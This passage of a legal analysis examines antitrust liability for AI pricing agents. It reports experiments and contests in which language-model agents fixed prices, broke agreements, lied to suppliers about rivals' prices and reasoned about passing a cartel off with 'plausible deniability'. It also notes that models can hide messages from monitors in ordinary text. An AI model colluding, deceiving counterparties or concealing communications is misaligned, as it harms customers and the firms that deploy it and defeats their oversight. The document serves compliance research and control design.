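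But the statute supports a simpler conclusion than Asil and Wollmann's. It treats the electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and its drafters wrote that the intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". On that view, the two firms make the agreement, just as a shop makes the sale when its website processes an order automatically, and the software needs no capacity of its own.

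A firm could object that its agent, unlike its website, did something the firm hadn't planned. Asil and Wollmann accept that the comparison with a tool becomes harder to defend as software grows more autonomous. The federal law on electronic contracts also applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so it doesn't settle when a firm is responsible for what its agent does.

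### When no human knew

An agreement is enough for a civil claim. For a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gypsum*, the case about plasterboard makers' phone calls, that prosecutors must also prove intent. A jury cannot presume intent just because prices were affected, but it can find intent if the defendant knew the probable consequences of its actions.

Asil and Wollmann argue that a model can have this knowledge. When they asked ChatGPT to choose one profit-maximising strategy for a market with two sellers, it chose collusion. It also wrote that collusion raises prices, harms consumers and is illegal in most countries. They give three reasons why a court could treat this as criminal intent.

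In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction under the Sherman Act and considered it irrelevant that no employee had been convicted. But the case against the company still rested on what an employee had said and done.

Their second reason is the doctrine of collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a clerk knew that a customer had cashed several cheques totalling more than $10,000, and another employee knew that the bank had to report such sums. The court added their knowledge together and held the bank guilty. In the email example, though, nobody at the first firm knows about the offer, so combining its employees' knowledge would not show that the firm knew about it unless the software's knowledge also counts, which is the point in dispute.

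The third reason is an analogy with psychopathy. Criminal law holds psychopaths responsible if they know that an act is wrong, even if they don't care. The analogy would answer the objection that software cannot be guilty because it has no conscience, but it does less to show that software knows anything in the legal sense. ChatGPT's answer to a general question about collusion is also poor evidence of what led an agent to send a particular email, and the agent's own notes from that minute would be better evidence.

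In the hypothetical, the manager who accepted the proposal is the only person who plainly knew of the agreement. If an agent accepted instead, the criminal case would depend entirely on the software's state of mind, and convicting either firm would come close to the strict liability that *Gypsum* rejected. Asil and Wollmann would reply that customers pay the same high price either way. That is a strong reason to make the firms pay damages but a weaker reason to convict them. As the law stands, the better view is that two agents can commit their firms to a price-fixing agreement, but that a crime requires a person who knew of it.

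### Why the firm answers for its agent

Asil and Wollmann attribute the model's conduct to its firm through *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees or agents commit in the course of their work. The Supreme Court extended it to corporate crime in 1909. For the company to be liable, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Courts read "scope" broadly, so a company is usually liable even if it had forbidden the act.

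A pricing agent easily meets both conditions, because its firm gave it the job of setting prices and the higher price benefits the firm. The agent has no money for a fine and cannot go to prison, so the conduct goes unpunished unless the firm is held liable.

The doctrine makes an employer liable for a wrong its agent has committed. In a civil case, the wrong is an agreement that raised prices, which the AI agents' messages can prove. Criminal liability requires the agent to have committed a crime, and if software cannot commit one, the doctrine gives no basis for convicting the firm. Civil liability for the firm is therefore much easier to justify than criminal liability.

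In a civil case, a customer can claim three times its loss, and a court can order the firm to stop using the agent for pricing. The plaintiff needs to show only that an agreement is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt.

### The Justice Department looks for a person

Glad, the prosecutor who asked in May 2026 when a language model could be a hub, also asked what changes when a conspirator uses an AI agent to coordinate with other conspirators' agents. He answered that intent lies with the people who choose to feed a system and rely on what it produces. In his view, intent depends on what a person knew and did, and someone who knowingly uses a system to do what would be illegal in person gains no legal advantage. He told companies that "The model did it" was "not compliance" and would lead to the next question. He said he was not making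 law, and he cited Asil and Wollmann without adopting their argument.

Glad's test depends on what people knew, whereas Asil and Wollmann are willing to treat software as having knowledge. In their example, a manager who had no idea that the model was emailing a competitor would probably not be liable under Glad's test. A manager who had seen a similar email in last month's log and left the model running would be. A manager who merely supervised the agent badly falls between the two, but should not face a criminal charge, because the Supreme Court wrote in *Gypsum* that recklessness and negligence "have no place" in criminal antitrust cases.

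Situations in which nobody knows may also be rarer than the hypothetical suggests. Glad listed the people who can see inside a pricing system, including engineers, data scientists, product managers and the account managers who sell it. He described them as both potential witnesses and potential defendants. Any of them might also report the firm in the hope of a reward, as the Department paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million, in January 2026. Taking legal advice first would not protect them, because a defendant can be convicted without knowing that price fixing is a crime.

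The company that supplies the model is less directly involved in the offence. If it sells a general-purpose model and a customer's agent uses it to write to a competitor, the supplier has not colluded with either firm. Its legal position would be worse if it knew that its customers' agents were fixing prices and adjusted the product to help them. The barristers McCormick and White (2026) suggest in *The robots are coming* that a supplier might also face claims in contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs, for failing to build in safeguards.

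### A Latvian contractor and three bids

European law depends less on proving intent, because Article 101 applies to businesses and covers negligent infringements as well as deliberate ones. The Court of Justice holds firms responsible for their employees' conduct even when senior managers knew nothing about it. Its reason, which *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015* (Wathelet, 2015) quotes, is that people who attend cartel meetings rarely have a mandate from their company to break the law.

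Wathelet was advising the Court in *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about an outside contractor. The Latvian city of Jūrmala had invited bids to supply food to educational institutions. A company called Pārtikas kompānija set its prices independently and sought legal help with its bid. The draft reached a subcontractor that was also preparing bids for two competitors, without telling Pārtikas kompānija. One of the subcontractor's employees used the draft as a reference and priced one competitor's bid about 5 percent below Pārtikas kompānija's, and the other's 5 percent below that. The Latvian competition authority fined all three bidders.

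The Court held that an independent contractor is a separate business, so its client is not automatically liable for what it does. According to Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, the client is liable for the contractor's part in a concerted practice only if one of three conditions is met:

- The contractor was really acting under the client's direction or control.
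- The client knew what the contractor and the competitors were trying to achieve and intended to contribute.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

A client does not meet the second condition if the contractor secretly used its figures to complete competitors' bids. The Court did not adopt Wathelet's proposal to presume the client liable unless it could show, among other things, that it had taken precautions when hiring and supervising the contractor.

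Sanchez-Graells welcomes this but criticises the third condition. The Court took it from *Anic*, where the firm had attended meetings with the other cartel members and could judge what they were likely to do. A client that has never met the conspirators has no basis for such a judgement, so any claim that it should have foreseen their conduct would be "pure speculation".

The criticism is persuasive for a law firm's subcontractor but less so for AI agents, because researchers can test their behaviour and publish the results. For example, *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that in one set of simulated auctions, every model tested used a message channel to agree on minimum prices. A firm that knows of such results and still lets its agent write to competitors unsupervised will find it hard to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable.

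### Is a rented agent staff or a contractor?

Most firms will rent their agents, so a firm accused of price fixing in Europe may argue that its agent was an independent contractor. The European Commission largely rejected this argument in its 2023 guidelines. It compared an algorithm to an employee, or to an outside consultant working under a firm's "direction or control", and concluded that the firm is liable for prices the algorithm sets.

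That comparison assumes the firm has control, which the firm would dispute. In the older cases on human sales agents, the questions were whether the agent itself took any economic risk and whether it worked for only one client, according to Wathelet's summary of the Commission's account. Another sign of control is that the provider has little autonomy in practice, according to Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law*.

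Suppose firm A pays vendor V a monthly fee for an agent, writes its instructions and can overrule its quotes. The agent quotes only for A, and A bears the loss if a quote is too low. V owns the software, but the agent does the work of a sales clerk, and a court should treat it as one. It matters little that nobody can predict the agent's every message, because the same is true of a clerk.

The answer could differ if V ran the whole service, negotiating for dozens of manufacturers, choosing the tactics, keeping its instructions secret and taking a share of each deal. V would then look like a contractor, and A would be liable only if one of the three conditions were met. If V's system used A's planned price to help B without telling A, A would be in much the same position as Pārtikas kompānija.

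The task the firm gave the agent may also matter. According to the Commission's summary, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal held in 2011 that a firm is not responsible for an agent's act that is completely distinct from the functions the firm gave the agent. This would not help a firm whose pricing agent fixes prices, but it might help one whose delivery-tracking agent starts bargaining with a competitor.

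The CMA tells businesses in its consumer law guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The guidance does not cover cartels, but the CMA is unlikely to be more forgiving about them.

### "Start Building Cartels"

The idea of an agent proposing a cartel became harder to dismiss on 5 February 2026, when an agent on Moltbook started a thread entitled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels". Moltbook, which had opened in late January, is a social network where AI agents post and vote and people are supposed only to watch. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the agent proposed that participants vote for one another's posts to build up the site's reputation points, then use the points to launch a shared digital token. It predicted that five to ten cartels would dominate "the agent economy"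 within six months and invited serious agents to message it privately.

Hundreds of comments followed. McCormick and White report that many discussed how to stop members from defecting, which is also a problem for human cartels. The thread has apparently since disappeared.

The evidence does not support the law firm Linklaters' description of the agents as having argued for cartels "effectively autonomously". People send their agents to Moltbook and can tell them what to post. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* notes that evidence of human orchestration on the site has since emerged. A cybersecurity lecturer quoted by McCormick and White called Moltbook "a wonderful piece of performance art".

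Even if no person suggested the thread, it was not price fixing, because the agents were not selling competing products and the proposal concerned votes and a token. Neither Addleshaw Goddard nor McCormick and White report that a cartel formed. But the thread shows that an agent can publish a coherent invitation to collude, explain why the others should join, and get replies about enforcement.

The thread may matter most as evidence of what firms can foresee. Addleshaw Goddard thinks the people in charge of such agents could be responsible for failing to prevent them from breaking competition law. The law firm admits this would be new, but considers it fairly easy to reconcile with existing cases on information exchange. The thread alone would not prove much against a fastener maker that had never heard of it, but the thread and the published tests together increasingly weaken any claim that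 a firm had no idea an agent could propose a cartel.

### A's and B's agents agree on $80

Suppose A and B each rent an agent, write its instructions and let it quote prices without approval. On Monday A's agent writes to B's, "We will charge $80 if you do." B's agent replies, "Agreed." From Tuesday both quote C $80 instead of $70. B had told its agent only to maximise profit, and nobody at B has read the messages. The table shows how A's legal position depends on what it told its agent.

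| A's instruction to its agent | C's claim for damages in the US | US criminal case against A | US criminal case against A's manager | Fine in the EU or UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get B to charge $80" | Strong | Strong, if B's reply counts as B's agreement | Strong, on the same condition | Likely |
| "Maximise profit" | Strong | Doubtful unless someone at A knew | Weak unless the manager knew | Likely |
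| "Maximise profit, but never discuss prices with competitors" | Still strong | Doubtful unless someone at A knew | Very weak unless the manager learned of the messages | Likely |

With the first instruction, A's manager has used the agent as a messenger, so Glad's test is easy to apply. But an agreement also requires B's acceptance, and the only acceptance came from B's software. A court would probably treat that reply as B's, because B gave its agent the power to quote $80 and the agent used it. If the court did not, A's manager would have proposed a cartel that nobody joined, and Section 1 would not apply.

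With the second instruction, nobody at either firm wanted a cartel. C can still sue, because the two messages are an offer and an acceptance, and C does not have to prove that a person read them. C overpays by $10,000 a month, so after six months it could claim $180,000, three times the overpayment. A prosecutor would need a person who knew about the agreement. If A's manager reads the log on Wednesday and leaves the price at $80, the manager is such a person from Wednesday onwards.

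The third instruction protects the manager more than the firm. It is good evidence that the manager did not want a cartel, but an American company is usually liable even when an employee disobeys orders. C would ask the court to treat the agent the same way. Linklaters warns that agents may treat an instruction to obey antitrust law as a side-constraint on their main goal, profit. The third instruction would also look less sincere if A had given the agent B's address and never checked what it sent.

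In Europe the ban would not protect A from liability either, as long as the agent counts as staff. The ban would help A more if V ran the agent as an independent contractor, because A could then use the ban to show that it neither intended a cartel nor accepted the risk of one. A would lose much of that protection if V had warned its customers that the agent sometimes ignored such bans and A had still let the agent keep writing to B.

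## Market experiments with language-model sellers

Much of the evidence on what a firm could foresee comes from experiments in which economists and AI testing companies had language models run simulated shops and recorded the prices the models set. The sellers can see each other's prices, and in some experiments they can also exchange messages. This matters legally because firms can form an agreement through messages, while firms that only react to each other's prices usually break no rule.

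### Measuring a price against competition

In most of the experiments without messages, the sellers have the same costs and offer slightly different products, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses only some of its customers. In each round, all the sellers set their prices at the same time and then see the results. Researchers compare these prices with the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and with the monopoly price, at which the sellers' combined profit is highest.

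*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) gives figures for four sellers whose product costs 1 to make. Each seller earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. But if three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

Lee measures the outcome with an index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

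If each seller earns 0.14, the index is (0.14 − 0.08) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.5, so the sellers earn half the extra profit a perfect cartel would. The index can also be low when prices are high, because sellers that charge far more than the monopoly price lose so many customers that they earn little.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer began this line of research. Earlier experiments had used simple programs that learn by trial and error, whereas a language model needs only written instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the simpler programs often need long training, during which competitors may be able to exploit them.

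Fish and colleagues ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 periods and told each to maximise its long-run profit. Each agent saw recent results and its own short notes. According to Lee, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had mentioned coordination to them. Their notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) report that small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high prices went, but that prices stayed above the competitive level under every wording. A court looking for intent in such an instruction would find only a request to make money, which is what most firms will write.

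GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the prices it chose are weak evidence of how today's agents would set prices. Researchers have since used the same design with other models.

### More sellers, less patience, unequal data

Keppo and colleagues used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025 that newer ones have overtaken. Their experiments took more than 2,000 hours of computing time. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to plan its profits, and they varied how much of its rival's price history it could see.

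| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one larger than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results on patience and data match the cartel arithmetic from the discussion of Agri Stats, in which impatience and slow detection both made cheating more attractive. Keppo and colleagues consider the data result experimental support for the theory behind the RealPage case. The support is fairly indirect, because they compared two well-informed sellers with a pair in which one knew less, whereas the RealPage decree takes competitors' non-public data away from every landlord.

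The increase in the markup from 22 to 36 percent with a third seller seems odd, since more sellers should make collusion harder. It may partly be because the competitive price falls when another seller joins, so the same price is a larger markup. In Lee's market, for example, the competitive price is about 1.47 with two sellers and 1.33 with four. In Keppo's experiment, the markup almost disappeared with five sellers.

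### Markets of mixed models

Lee tested whether that pattern holds for other models, and whether sellers that use different models still keep prices high. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Each was set to reason as little as possible. Lee ran eleven combinations of these models 20 times each. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods, and Lee measured the last 50. All four models were still available in September 2026, but they are much weaker than the best models. The table shows eight of the combinations.

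| The four sellers | Index | Average price | Runs that settled on stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
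| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13 percent more than the competitive price, close to the 11 percent that Keppo and colleagues found with four DeepSeek agents. Four Claude sellers charged more than 40 percent above the competitive price. A firm should not assume that a market with four sellers is safe, because the price drop that Keppo and colleagues found may be due as much to the model as to the number of sellers.

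The GPT sellers had the highest average price and the lowest profits. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level without settling, and their notes contained a rule to stay near their rivals but no calculation of profit. Buyers paid more than a well-run cartel would have charged, although the sellers had not colluded in any useful sense. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini seller had posted in the first period, and each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative result.

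On average, markets that mixed models were about as profitable for the sellers as markets with a single model, and the pairing of Gemini with Claude was the most profitable of all. A and B would therefore gain little from arguing that their agents are less likely to coordinate because they come from different companies. Only the market with one of each model fell clearly below the average for single-model markets. If mixing made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 2 percent of the time in a single comparison, but the figure rises to about 12 percent once Lee corrects for having tested seven mixtures, which weakens the evidence that mixing lowered profits. GPT may also explain part of the gap, since no combination that included it settled in more than 5 of 20 runs.

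Lee describes a similar finding by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Keppo and colleagues broke coordination by matching a language model with one of the older trial-and-error programs. This pairing kept the markup between 2 and 8 percent.

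The seller that raised the price rarely gained the most, so a court that identified the ringleader by its profits would usually pick the wrong firm. Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

The agents' notes would not help a plaintiff much either. "Collude" or "collusion" appeared in about a third of DeepSeek's notes and in a fifth to a quarter of Claude's and Gemini's, although none of these agents could send a message. DeepSeek used the words most, yet prices were much lower with four DeepSeek sellers than with four Claude sellers. A note containing the word "collusion" would be a striking exhibit, but it would not prove that the agent had contact with a rival.

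### The same model with a different set-up

Bichler and colleagues found that a firm can change the outcome without changing the model. They used a more competitive market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer, as if C bought all its fasteners from whichever of A and B charged less. In theory, competition in such a market drives the price down to cost. After ten million periods, 25 of 28 pairings of conventional learning programs had ended near the competitive price.

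Language models could keep prices high in the same market when they saw the full history of their rival's prices and posted one price each period. Their prices moved towards the competitive level when they instead saw a summary of their own profits and chose, every 25 periods, the probabilities a program would use to draw prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs to examine how a firm has deployed its agent, as well as the agent's instructions and underlying model.

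This is useful to a firm that wants to lower its risk, because the firm can choose what its agent sees. It also makes the experiments harder to use against a particular defendant. If A's agent never reads full price histories, A's lawyers could reasonably object to evidence about agents that do.

### Would anyone punish a cheat?

Economists usually distinguish a cartel from high prices in general by how the other members respond when one cheats by cutting its price. If they don't respond, nothing deters members from undercutting the cartel. Most experiments record only prices and profits, so if no seller cut its price, they cannot show how the others would have responded.

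To test whether sellers punish price cuts, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a market in progress and force one seller in the copy to cut its price. They then compare the rival's next moves in the copy and the original. For example, both sellers may be charging 1.81 when the researchers force one down to 1.63. If the rival goes to 1.63 in the copy and stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. A seller that only maximised its current profit would match less than half of such a cut, so a response well above that counts as punishment if it also makes the cut unprofitable.

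Of the nine untrained pricing agents Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2, since superseded, punished cheating. It matched price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions had looked like a cartel. Several of the other agents seemed to price by habit. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which should not matter to a seller reasoning about profit, some agents' prices changed relative to the benchmarks. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Lee similarly found that once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about a fifth of the time.

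Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The result depended on the opponent:

- Against copies of itself, the model learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore its rival.
- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high but never to punish.
- Against a rival that cheated, it learned to match price cuts. In four of nine attempts this was enough to enforce high prices, and only against large cuts. A cheat still gained from a cut of 5 percent but lost from one of 20 percent.

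Two copies of the model that never punished a rival's price cuts earned the same cartel-level profits as two copies of the model that did, and a court could not tell from their prices which pair was which.

Tran and Yu showed that Sethi's proposed test for punishment in a simulated market is workable, but the test would clear most of the language models they examined, including some that charged far more than the competitive price. If A's agent is simply bad at pricing, an order to stop punishing B would not help C. But a lack of punishment does not help a firm whose agent has sent a promise, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if nobody enforces it.

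### Sellers with a chat channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tests the effect of messages by running the same market with and without them. The market was a double auction lasting 30 rounds. In a double auction, sellers post the prices they want, buyers post the prices they will pay, and a trade happens when a buyer's price is at least as high as a seller's.

Sellers that could message each other tried to coordinate much more often than sellers that could not. They kept their asking prices above the competitive level, and those prices grew more alike over time. Sellers that could not message each other showed some inclination to cooperate, but stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) also found significantly higher prices when sellers could communicate.

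The sellers that could exchange messages made less total profit over the 30 rounds, perhaps because they asked for too much and lost sales. They earned more from their high prices towards the end. In the United States their agreement would still be illegal per se, but a buyer could recover damages only if it had paid more. The experiment dates from July 2025, and newer models have replaced those available then.

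In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post about eight-round auctions, all the models agreed on minimum prices through an optional message channel and then enforced them, though their instructions had not suggested this. The post is good evidence that a channel is enough for a cartel to form. It is weaker evidence of how much the channel changed prices, because measuring that requires a comparison like the one in the double auction. Knudsen (2026) reported in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that Anthropic's test of how well agents work together also led to price cooperation, along with sabotage.

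Researchers have also shown that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a log with no visible proposal does not rule out communication.

### The vending-machine contests

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has the longest record of testing agents that can write to their competitors. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

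Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in Vending-Bench early in 2026. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!", as Futurism reported. Its successor, Opus 4.8, sometimes refused to collude. In one note, quoted in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it rejected raising prices with a competitor as "risky and probably against the rules".

In June, Claude Fable 5 played five games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 proposed every cartel, that Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and that GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six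 times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share in which it tried to coordinate was more than twice as high.

Fable 5's private reasoning would interest a prosecutor. In one run, the reasoning described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later included the option of proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A real manager who read such a log would have the knowledge that matters under Glad's test.

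### A floor of $2.15 that lasted no time at all

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, competed in July on a simulated street in San Francisco. They used human names and knew that the others were AI models, but not which ones. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

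Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it would not report the scheme, then matched the price of $2.14. Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Management sent its standard reply to every message, which was that it had received the report and might or might not act on it.

By the end of the contest, Opus 5 had broken 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times. At first, the cheating saved buyers only one cent on a $2.15 drink. At a real firm, Sol's complaint would have reached a manager as an email describing the cartel, so the firm could not have claimed that nobody there had heard of it.

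These models punished cheating more visibly than most of the agents that Tran and Yu tested. Opus 5 matched the lower price within about a day and wrote an angry explanation. A court could much more easily infer an agreement from such an exchange than from two prices that happened to fall at the same time.

### Three newer models that did not collude

In the most recent contest, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without forming a cartel, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

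Four games are a small sample, and a cartel needs a willing partner, so the absence of a cartel is weak evidence about any single model. The thirty refusals are better evidence, because Opus 5.5 refused regardless of whether its rivals would have agreed. Newer versions have replaced Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the worst results come from models that a firm should no longer be using. But the results also changed quickly between models. Opus 4.8 colluded less often than earlier Claude models, Fable 5 colluded more, and Opus 5 colluded in every game. By summer, a firm that relied on last spring's tests could have overestimated or underestimated the risk of collusion.

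### Leaks, lies and supplier prices

The September contest also gives some idea of what purchasing agents disclose when they bargain with suppliers, although Andon Labs counted the agents' lies, not how often they leaked information. All three models volunteered figures about other suppliers' prices, many of them false.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested but been refused, and the new supplier matched it. In another run, it sent a new supplier a long, false list of its previous distributor's prices. Every figure was the real price multiplied by about 0.79, so a supplier that guessed the factor could have worked out a competitor's entire price list.

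Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that was charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the first wholesaler was already charging $2.45.

Invented quotes complicate the hub-and-spoke cases. If C's agent writes to B that "A has quoted $68", a court cannot take the message as proof that A quoted anything. An invented low price will usually push B's price down, which helps C. An invented high price would be more harmful. If C's agent wrongly told B that A was about to charge $80, B might raise its own price, and A could face questions about a price it never planned to charge. A's best defence would be its own record of its quotes.

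### Rerunning the agents for a court

An expert could try to rerun an AI agent's pricing decision to see what it would have charged without a competitor's message. In most cartel cases, nobody can do this for a sales director who took a phone call. Suppose A's agent tells B's agent that A will charge $80, and B's agent raises its quote. The expert could use Tran and Yu's method to copy B's agent as it was just before the message, give the message to half of the copies and compare their quotes. If the copies with the message averaged $79 and the others $70, C would have good evidence that the message raised the price. B would have a good defence if both groups averaged $79 because steel had become more expensive.

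The expert would need many copies, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Tran and Yu changed nothing, copies running on their own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls, while copies they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 percent. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the trial, so a firm that expects a dispute should save the exact version, instructions and notes its agent used.

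The experiments without messages suggest that C would also have difficulty calculating its loss, because it must compare what it paid with what it would have paid if the agents had never communicated. If the agents would have charged $78 anyway, just by watching each other's prices, then the messages that raised the price to $80 cost C only $2 a unit, or $2,000 a month on 1,000 units. Against the old price of $70, the loss would be $10,000 a month. C would prefer a comparison with the double auction, in which sellers without messages returned to competitive prices, while A and B would prefer a comparison with Lee's four Claude sellers.

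Both sides could also question how realistic the simulations are. In the pricing experiments, a formula replaces the customers, so no customer can bargain, complain to a regulator or look for a new supplier. In the vending contests, management never intervenes, and the models often realise that the business is not real. Fable 5 thought it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that colludes because it thinks nobody gets hurt might behave better with real customers. But Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it feared a penalty, and an agent with that motive might behave worse wherever it expects no one to check.

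Evidence from real markets is still limited, and it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Where two stations had a local market to themselves, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That supports the finding that pricing systems can raise prices together, and it fits what Keppo and colleagues found when they paired a language model with a different kind of program. But petrol stations post their prices on signs and change them often, so software can easily follow a rival's prices. A and B quote privately to a single customer, so their agents would learn much less about each other unless someone told them.

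## Design rules for agents that deal with rivals' agents

A firm can lower its antitrust risk by limiting what its agent learns about rivals and what it tells them. The CMA published advice on this in March 2026, and the US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024) lists the questions prosecutors ask about a company's precautions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes more technical controls.

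Reid and colleagues point out that collusion differs from most failures of AI agents because the firm that deploys the agent usually profits at its customers' expense. A seller therefore has little commercial reason to restrain its agent unless its rivals have to do the same. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared platforms write the controls into their rules for everyone.

### What the agent may know

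The CMA tells businesses to make sure that rivals' confidential information does not influence their prices in any way, even if they never receive it directly. This rule targets information exchange. If A's price does not depend on B's data, vendor V cannot carry B's plans into A's quotes. The RealPage decree allows some older data from competitors, but using old or averaged data gives little protection in a market with two sellers, so A's agent should use only A's own records and public information.

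V also has to keep its customers apart, with separate files, memory and training data for A and B. Glad told companies to find out what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, and to document why any pooling of rivals' data is lawful. A cannot check from its own records whether V keeps the data separate, so it needs a contract that lets an auditor test V's system. The auditor could create a dummy competitor, change its stock from 200 units to 20,000 and see whether A's recommended price moves.

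Separating the data does not stop A's agent from watching B's public prices and reacting to them.

### Whom the agent may write to

An agent that can write freely to a competitor can propose an agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing free text with fixed fields and confining agents to monitored channels. These limits make an open offer such as "we will charge $80 if you do" much harder to send. They also remove an easy way to hide information. The CMA notes that researchers have shown that agents told not to share sensitive information can conceal it in a message about the weather.

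Fixed fields can still carry a code, as the airlines' footnotes did. If A's agent can request any number of units from B, a request for 180 could come to mean "I propose $80". A could prevent this by ordering in lots of 100 and having its stock system, not the agent, fill in the number.

Banning all contact between the agents of rival firms A and B would be simpler, but A sometimes has a good reason to buy from B. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an unsolved problem. A can avoid much of this difficulty by using a separate agent to buy from B and giving that agent no access to the prices A charges its customers.

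### When a rival writes first

A's agent could discard, refuse or report a message from B. Discarding it unread helps A argue in Europe that it was unaware of B's plans, but deleting it also destroys A's proof. The US Department of Justice asks how a company preserves its electronic messages, including those that disappear automatically. A should therefore store B's message where its pricing agent cannot read it.

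Refusing gives A the protection of public distancing. Having an ordinary program send a fixed text is safer than letting the agent compose a reply, because an agent that writes its own replies can bargain with B as well as argue.

An employee should quickly decide whether to report the message. Glad said a company seeking leniency from the Justice Department is racing both other companies and its own staff, who may want a whistleblower's reward. Glad warned that the company can lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel is still scheduling a meeting. The CMA also offers whistleblowers rewards of up to £250,000.

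### Records, audits and approval

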